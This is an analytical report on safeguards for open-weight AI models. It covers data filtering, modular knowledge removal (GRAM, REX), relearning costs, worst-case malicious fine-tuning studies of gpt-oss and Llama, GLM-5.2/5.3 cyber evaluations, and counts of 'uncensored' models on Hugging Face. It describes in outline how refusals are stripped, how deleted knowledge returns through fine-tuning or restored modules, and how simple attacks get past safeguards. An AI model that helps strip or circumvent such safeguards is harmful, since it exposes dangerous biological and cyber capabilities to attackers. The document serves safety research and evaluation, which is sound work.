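Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and put the abstracts in the prompt. Fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking, and filtering can't make up for that because it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt.

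How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for dangerous information could read it without a model, so the model may contribute little. That seems right when a single abstract answers the question. A capable model might contribute more by combining many papers and explaining them to a beginner, but the experiment did not measure this.

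The same weakness can be an advantage for a hosted model. A provider could filter the training data and then let only vetted biologists use the model with a specialised database.

### Filtering single tokens

Dropping whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject, since a dangerous paragraph may sit in a long and otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, have a classifier mark individual tokens instead. The model still reads the marked tokens, but the training program leaves them out of the loss:

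$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model therefore never gets practice in predicting text on the unwanted subject. In a stricter version, the program also replaces the marked tokens with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them at all.

Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology by filtering the training data. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With the stricter version of the filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the matching unfiltered model used about a 30th of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical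 exams. Filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.

They also fine-tuned the models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that had largely failed in the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues. Among the models with 1.8 billion weights, the one with the stricter token filter needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one with the milder token filter needed three times as many, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

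That last figure is far from the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so neither refutes the other. But they suggest that the benefit of filtering documents varies a lot, and that a developer shouldn't assume a factor of ten.

Filtering could interfere with refusal training if a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the stricter token filter refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So a developer can combine filtering with refusal training, but it may have to choose a kind of filter that allows this.

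### Selective gradient masking

All filters miss some dangerous documents, and training on a missed document updates all of the model's weights. Another group of methods allows dangerous text in the training data but is designed to control which weights it updates. The developer deletes those weights after training.

Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. (A gradient is the list of small corrections that training computes for the weights.) They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups.

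| Training text | Reserved weights during the computation | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | In use | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | In use | All |

Training as described in the second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little damage. The third row covers documents that a filter would miss. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes those weights too, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from that text.

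The researchers measured this with a model of 64 million weights that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

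With an ordinary filter, leakage is 100% by definition. In the tests, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the 64-million-weight model is tiny.

A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on the full dataset. This took 350 steps, the same number needed by a model trained without any biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science data. A model treated with RMU needed 50 steps.

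These step counts are far below the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, but each step here used 260,000 tokens of biology, compared with about 30,000 tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The model with deleted weights needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, and the RMU model needed 13 million. Biology made up 3.7% of the original Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens. The model with deleted weights therefore needed about two thirds as much biology as the original text contained, as one would expect if it had to learn the subject again. The RMU model needed about a tenth, which fits the view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge.

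The method needed 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. The researchers judged its success by how well the models predicted text, because models of this size are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers, who work at AE Studio, developed the method, GRAM, with Anthropic so that a provider could give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else without training a separate model for each kind of customer.

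Before training starts, they widen each layer with a small module of additional units for every sensitive subject. In simplified form, the layer then computes

$$y=\sum_{i\in G}v_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x)+\sum_k m_k\sum_{i\in M_k}v_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $\sigma$ is a fixed function, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the weights of unit $i$. The first sum runs over the general units $G$ and the second over the modules $M_k$. Each $m_k$ is 1 if module $k$ is on and 0 if it is off.

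When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on, and both it and the general units help to predict the next token. But training changes the module's weights more often than the general ones, which it sometimes freezes entirely, so most of what the model learns from the text ends up in the module. When the model trains on ordinary text, the modules are usually off. The program occasionally switches one on at random so that the model can handle ordinary text whichever modules are present later. To remove virology, the developer deletes the virology module, which removes its term from the second sum.

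The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. It trained on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million for each subject. To express the results, Roland and colleagues look up when an ordinary model, trained on everything, first predicted a subject equally well. If that happened at time $t$ in a training run of length $T$, the score is

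$$R=\frac{t}{T}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

Deleting GRAM's modules lowered scores on the deleted subjects nearly as much as never training on them, and left general performance close to that of the ordinary model. One training run produced five versions of the model. Filtering would have required five runs. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the deleted subjects. The GRAM and filtered models strongly resisted relearning them, while a model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt regained almost all of its lost performance. When the researchers removed half of the labels, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did.

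The researchers repeated a simpler version of the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject, and the less of that gap fine-tuning closed. In absolute terms, though, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it can do, and it may still be able to do a lot even if it is far behind a very capable model.

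Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into a chat assistant, which a developer would have to do before releasing one.

### Removable experts

Selective gradient masking and GRAM require training from scratch, so they can't be applied to existing models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move knowledge within a model that has already been trained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

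REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that dangerous text activates more than ordinary text does. In further training, dangerous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text updates only the old ones, while additional penalties train the router to send dangerous text to the new experts. The developer deletes the new experts before release. Some of the dangerous knowledge remains in the other weights, so the developer also applies a light version of RMU to them.

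Jin and colleagues tested three open-weight models with tens of billions of weights. The table shows their scores on the public biology test.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Developer fine-tunes first and deletes afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
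| Fine-tuning after deletion | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

The researchers emphasise the fourth row, in which the developer does its ordinary fine-tuning with the new experts still in place. Most of the dangerous knowledge that comes back during this training goes into those experts and is deleted with them. This is useful for a developer preparing a release, but a person who downloads the model can only fine-tune what is left after the deletion, so the last row is closer to their situation. In that row, fine-tuning restored more than half of the lost score for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and just under half for Gemma 4, even though the researchers had removed the life sciences from the general instruction data they used. Fine-tuning on biology would presumably restore more.

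For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores in the last row are almost the same as those in the second. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU's suppression but not the effect of the deletion. If so, deletion is the part of the method that survives fine-tuning, but on its own it lowered the score by only about 20 points, and by nine for Gemma 4.

General knowledge also declined somewhat. Qwen3.5's score on a broad test fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects. Removing cybersecurity knowledge instead lowered the score by less than two points.

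### Deleting a module or switching it off

Confining dangerous knowledge to a module protects an open-weight release only if the developer removes the module's weights from the released file. In GRAM's formula, switching off module $k$ means setting $m_k$ to 0 in the program that runs the model, so the switch is a runtime safety control. If the developer ships the complete file with virology switched off, anyone who has the file can set $m_k$ back to 1, however carefully the developer trained the module.

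On a hosted service, the provider chooses which modules are on. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so the provider can give each customer only the modules that customer needs.

A developer who deletes a module before release also has to keep that module secret. When Jin and colleagues put the removed experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. To get the dangerous version of a public model, a thief would need to steal only the removed experts and the matching part of the router, which make a much smaller file than the whole model.

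### The gpt-oss result and the problem of hacking

In contrast to these successes, OpenAI reported that filtering did little for gpt-oss, a far larger model than those in the filtering experiments. One possible reason is the filter, which OpenAI reused from an earlier model. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering by 2025, including OpenAI, gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the problem was OpenAI's filter or filtering as a method.

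Scale is another possible reason. If 0.1% of a text collection deals with a dangerous subject and a filter misses 2% of that, 11 million dangerous tokens get through in a collection of 550 billion, and 220 million in one 20 times as large. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI did train gpt-oss on trillions of tokens. Shilov and colleagues cite research finding that the amount of deliberately planted text needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, larger models need better filters.

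In Rathi and Radford's work and the GRAM experiments, filtering became more effective with scale when filtered models were compared with unfiltered ones of the same size. As models get larger, filtering can set them back by a growing factor and still leave them with enough knowledge to be dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as technical details about viruses. It seems to work badly for general tendencies, such as being rude or trying to help with harmful requests, which require no specialist knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on text with the toxic and harmful material removed, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text.

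Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because much of it is ordinary programming. A filter could remove some facts about particular attacks, since they appear in few documents. But finding a flaw in a program requires reading code and working out what it does, and programmers need the same skill to fix the flaw. A developer can't filter out that skill without making the model worse at the work most customers want from it.

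The experiments on removable parts don't resolve this. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test from 57.6% to 28.2%, and GRAM separated text on cybersecurity from other text and code. The multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, while GRAM's result measures how well a model predicts text. A model could do badly on both measures and still find flaws in software by reasoning about the code.

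### What relearning costs

Each of these 10,000-step runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about \$100 at an assumed rental price of \$3 per processor per hour. That is in line with the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues give for thousands of steps.

In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) accept that the number of steps is a weak barrier, because someone who can carry out 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill for thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get. Making the WMDP tests and accompanying text collections cost more than \$200,000, and they suggest that material for teaching a model a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help.

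If the material costs $D$ and each step costs $c$, relearning with $T$ steps costs

$$C=D+cT$$

At \$100 for 10,000 steps, $c$ is one cent. If the material costs \$20,000, doubling the number of steps from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the total by only 0.5%. On these figures, a defence that doubles the number of steps adds almost no protection, and the protection comes from the cost of the material, $D$.

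The size of $D$ is uncertain. The \$200,000 paid for test questions as well as text, and covered chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, so it probably overstates the cost of collecting text on one subject. But the WMDP material is a fairly harmless substitute, and few people know enough to assemble the dangerous kind. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into collecting such material affects what a model learns from it.

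Also, only the first person to do the work pays the full cost. Anyone who receives the collection from them pays only for the computation, and anyone who receives the retrained weights pays for neither.

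## Tests of what a model can do without its safeguards

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the most determined user could do with them. That user can run the model without runtime controls and undo its refusal training, so a test for open release has to measure what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse.

Without its safeguards, a model can perform very differently from the released version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the expert level of roughly 20%.

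A dangerous capability also matters less if people can already get it elsewhere. Let $C(m)$ be model $m$'s score on some test of dangerous ability, $a(m)$ the model after modification $a$, $A$ the set of modifications a holder could afford, and $O$ the open-weight models that people can already download. The release of $m$ then adds

$$\Delta(m)=\max_{a\in A}C(a(m))-\max_{m'\in O}\,\max_{a\in A}C(a(m'))$$

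If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, the release gives a malicious person nothing new on that test.

To estimate the first term before release, an outside auditor needs the model's weights, or at least a version without refusals, and enough computing power to train it further. Access to the developer's API isn't enough. Anybody can run such tests after the release, but by then the developer can no longer withhold the model.

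### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

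The researchers reduced the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its general abilities.

One comparison model was a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The others were three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how gpt-oss, after malicious fine-tuning, compared with these models in biology.

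| Test | Expert level | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | Too close to all three to separate |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

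The model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task. They ran four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, so they underestimated the second term of the formula, which makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. They probably underestimated the first term too, which has the opposite effect. By their own account they had limited training data and simple tools, and they didn't try giving the model the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues expect that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, which seems right for web access and fine-tuning, but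 the study can't show how much a better-equipped attacker would have gained.

gpt-oss had never refused any of the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find hidden text. Further training raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's. The researchers also built five simulated networks that required a sequence of steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on these without hints.

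Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, having trouble with tools or giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. Extra attempts raised the success rate only slowly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought so many tries might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

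These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models, without substantially advancing them. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. Suppose developers regard a four-point gain on some test as negligible. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the best open model's score by 40 points. A developer therefore has to consider the first term of the formula by itself as well as $\Delta$.

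The comparison with o3 has a similar problem. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, which had monitoring and account bans, so an equally capable model without those controls would still have given attackers something new. The comparison was reassuring mainly because OpenAI considered o3 itself to be below the dangerous level.

### The safety gap in Llama 3

OpenAI's study examined one model in depth. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, examined how the effect of removing safeguards depends on a model's size. The researchers, from the organisation FAR.AI, tested five Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They asked each model openly dangerous questions about biological weapons and recorded how often it complied. They measured its knowledge separately, with the biology part of WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models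 rarely refuse them. Multiplying the two gives what they call effective dangerous capability:

$$E=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance rate},\qquad \text{safety gap}=E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}}$$

Accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance typically rose from under 5% to as much as 95%. If we take 5% and 95% for both models, $E$ goes from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest, so the gap grows from about 0.49 to 0.77. (These are rough upper figures, because not every modified model reached 95%.)

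Before the researchers removed the safeguards, $E$ was below 0.05 for most of the models, whatever their size. The exception was the 70-billion-weight model, which complied much more often than the others. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest model was about as safe as the smallest, although it contained far more knowledge.

The raw accuracies understate the larger model's advantage. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so if a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k+0.25(1-k)$. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to $k=40\%$, and one of 85% to $k=80\%$. The small model's share may be below 40%, since always picking the longest answer beats random guessing on this test.

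$E$ is also a crude measure. Accuracy times compliance equals the chance of a correct, compliant answer only if the dangerous questions are no harder than the harmless ones and a model's willingness to answer is unrelated to whether it knows the answer. Dombrowski and colleagues note that their measure may be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions. They know of no public set of dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

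Removing refusals also sometimes made models worse at answering harmless trivia questions. One kind of modification lowered their accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models, while another kind hardly affected it. The researchers applied both kinds to the 70-billion-weight model and its smaller relatives, but lacked the hardware to apply the second kind to the largest model.

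The same pattern appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Two families, both now old, don't establish a general law, but the mechanism is simple enough that it should apply to other models whose developers rely on refusals. Larger models know more, and if refusals hide nearly all of that knowledge, removing them exposes more in a larger model.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Some newer open models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-published Tse and colleagues' risk framework, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive cybersecurity tasks and biology tasks with both good and bad uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and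 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in both subjects.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests in these tests, so it had almost no safety gap on these tasks. What it would do as released was already close to what it could do without safeguards, and an evaluator could learn most of what mattered without changing the weights. Never refusing isn't always a fault in such tests, since biologists and security engineers have legitimate reasons to ask for much of the same help.

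Z.AI announced a more capable successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Anthropic tested it and published the results in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this comparison. The exact figure makes little difference for an open-weight model, though, because anyone who hosts the model can circumvent its safeguards, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

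The more important change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was in capability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs simulated attacks with several dependent stages. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of them. The model often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but got no further. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that about two months later, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

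A year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 had finished any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The networks and scenarios differ, so the results don't measure progress precisely, but they show that o3 is no longer a useful stand-in for frontier models and that an open model can now sometimes do the kind of multi-stage work at which gpt-oss failed.

Memory may account for part of GLM-5.3's success in other tests. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular asked the model to find flaws in open-source software, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In those runs, the model may have recalled a known flaw instead of discovering it. An attacker could still use a recalled flaw against unpatched software, but recalling one is weak evidence that the model can find flaws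 in unfamiliar code.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models stay a few months behind closed ones, that is also roughly how long runtime controls can keep a new capability out of general use. Suppose the open model $m$ came out on date $t(m)$. Its lag behind the closed models $c$ is the time since one of them first did as well:

$$L(m)=t(m)-\min\{t(c): C(c)\ge C(m)\}$$

Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates that open models lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months in general capabilities. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cybersecurity capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and on simulated networks that require long attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open model is 4 to 7 months behind.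 The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

| Open model | Test | Closed models with a similar result | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
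| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier, so its lag there was more than seven months. Open models seem to catch up sooner on individual skills than on long attacks, although AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. One of the tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of around 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

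AISI also cautioned that the lag might change. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and no open model had yet matched them. GLM-5.3 came out in August. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. The article also cites an estimate by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which CAISI belongs, that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American systems by around four months. The gap still looks larger on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. The April jump therefore gave defenders little extra time against single attacks, and perhaps more against multi-stage ones.

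Anthropic used the time before open models catch up to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Their work will still be useful after open models catch up, as long as maintainers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

Open models' lower prices narrow the practical difference between them and closed models. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly \$85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. More attempts help a good deal with a step that the model sometimes completes, but not with one it can never complete.

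AISI's comparison covers only cybersecurity, so applying its figures to biology would be a mistake. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on biology tasks is consistent with AISI's results, but it comes from a single evaluation.

### What developers publish

Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported tests with harmful fine-tuning before release. Most technical reports for such models contain no tampering tests. Dombrowski and colleagues reported similar findings in mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported that Qwen 2.5 had low rates of compliance with harmful requests, apparently measured with safeguards in place.

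Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI warned that GLM-5.3 was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.AI published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, and that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.AI then released the weights under a permissive licence.

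Scores for hacking ability are more useful than refusal rates because they measure what the model can do. For a model that hardly ever refuses, these scores may come close to the worst case, but they don't show how much better the model would get with further training in hacking.

### Limits of worst-case tests

A developer can search only the modifications in $A$ that it knows about and has the resources to try. Casper and colleagues note that trying every combination of method and setting would take too much computation, and that nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely skip. They also cite evidence that simple changes can raise a model's performance well above its advertised level. As people invent better methods, $A$ grows, and the first term of the formula can rise years after the release, when the developer can no longer change the model.

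Tools create the same problem. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. Someone could later connect the same weights to a better search engine, specialised laboratory or security software, or a program that divides work among several copies of the model. These tools might help a model less if it never learned the subject, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

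Inferring actual harm from a test score is even harder. In the biology tests, the models answered questions about experiments, but nobody measured whether the answers would help a person succeed in a laboratory. In the cybersecurity tests, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove a model could break into a well-defended company.

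Low scores are easier to interpret, as long as the testers have tried hard to raise them. Wallace and colleagues regard poor performance on simulated networks as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but they don't think good performance proves that the model has reached the High level. In August 2025, OpenAI could use this reasoning for gpt-oss, which scored 0%. A developer whose model completes three of 13 scenarios needs evidence about defended networks, which these tests don't provide.

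## What has happened to models after release

People who remove the refusals from an open-weight model often publish the altered model. Most of these models are on Hugging Face, so journalists and researchers can count them, but it is much harder to find out how people use them.

### How many altered models there are

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report on WXXI News, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 in July under a few common labels. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000 results for a single search phrase.

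Researchers have searched more widely for uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used long lists of keywords, while *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced which models were derived from others and which were trained on known datasets.

| Date | Count | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models altered by one method | WXXI News |
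| August 2025 (publication) | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | Lin and colleagues |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match any of about 20 keywords | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one method | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels | Stokel-Walker |
| September 2026 (publication) | 12,182 | Altered models, compressed copies and merges | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
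| October 2026 | Over 8,000 | Results for one search phrase | CBS News |

The number didn't fall between September 2025 and May 2026. The earlier count in the table is higher because it used more keywords, including "roleplay", which also matches models that nobody altered to produce harmful answers.

Many Hugging Face repositories, which are folders of files, hold versions of the same model. After somebody uploads an altered model, other people often compress it to fit on smaller machines and upload the compressed copies separately. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 12,182 repositories, made up of 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges, which combine the weights of several models. The tenfold rise that NPR reported is good evidence that altered models have become much easier to find, but the number of different models may have grown by less.

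Keyword searches also return false alarms and miss altered models. The same study's search found 17,727 repositories, of which a language model rejected 5,367 (30%) as false alarms. A keyword search misses altered models whose pages don't mention the alteration. Lin and colleagues found some of these because the pages named a training dataset full of harmful answers. They checked 84 of their models at random and confirmed that all were uncensored, but their definition was broad enough to include Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unaltered model with no built-in moderation that people had downloaded more than 19 million times.

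### What downloads measure

The developer of one program for removing refusals told the Financial Times that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counts 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories it studied, using Hugging Face's counters, which gave no figure for 837 of them. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

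These totals don't show how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again for every new server, while one download can supply an app with thousands of customers. Uploaders can also inflate the totals. In May 2026, a repository impersonating an OpenAI model showed 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, and the security company that exposed it thought the figure was "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

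Most people who use altered models probably run them on machines they control. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to models from many hosts. The filters and monitoring that hosting companies can apply therefore reach few people who use altered models.

### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The newspaper and Alice, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. That model answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details and stories describing child sexual abuse.

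The test adds to the earlier experiments by showing that undoing refusal training takes little skill, since a newspaper could do it in a few minutes. The published account doesn't establish whether the dangerous answers were correct, so it is weaker evidence of what the models could help someone do. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

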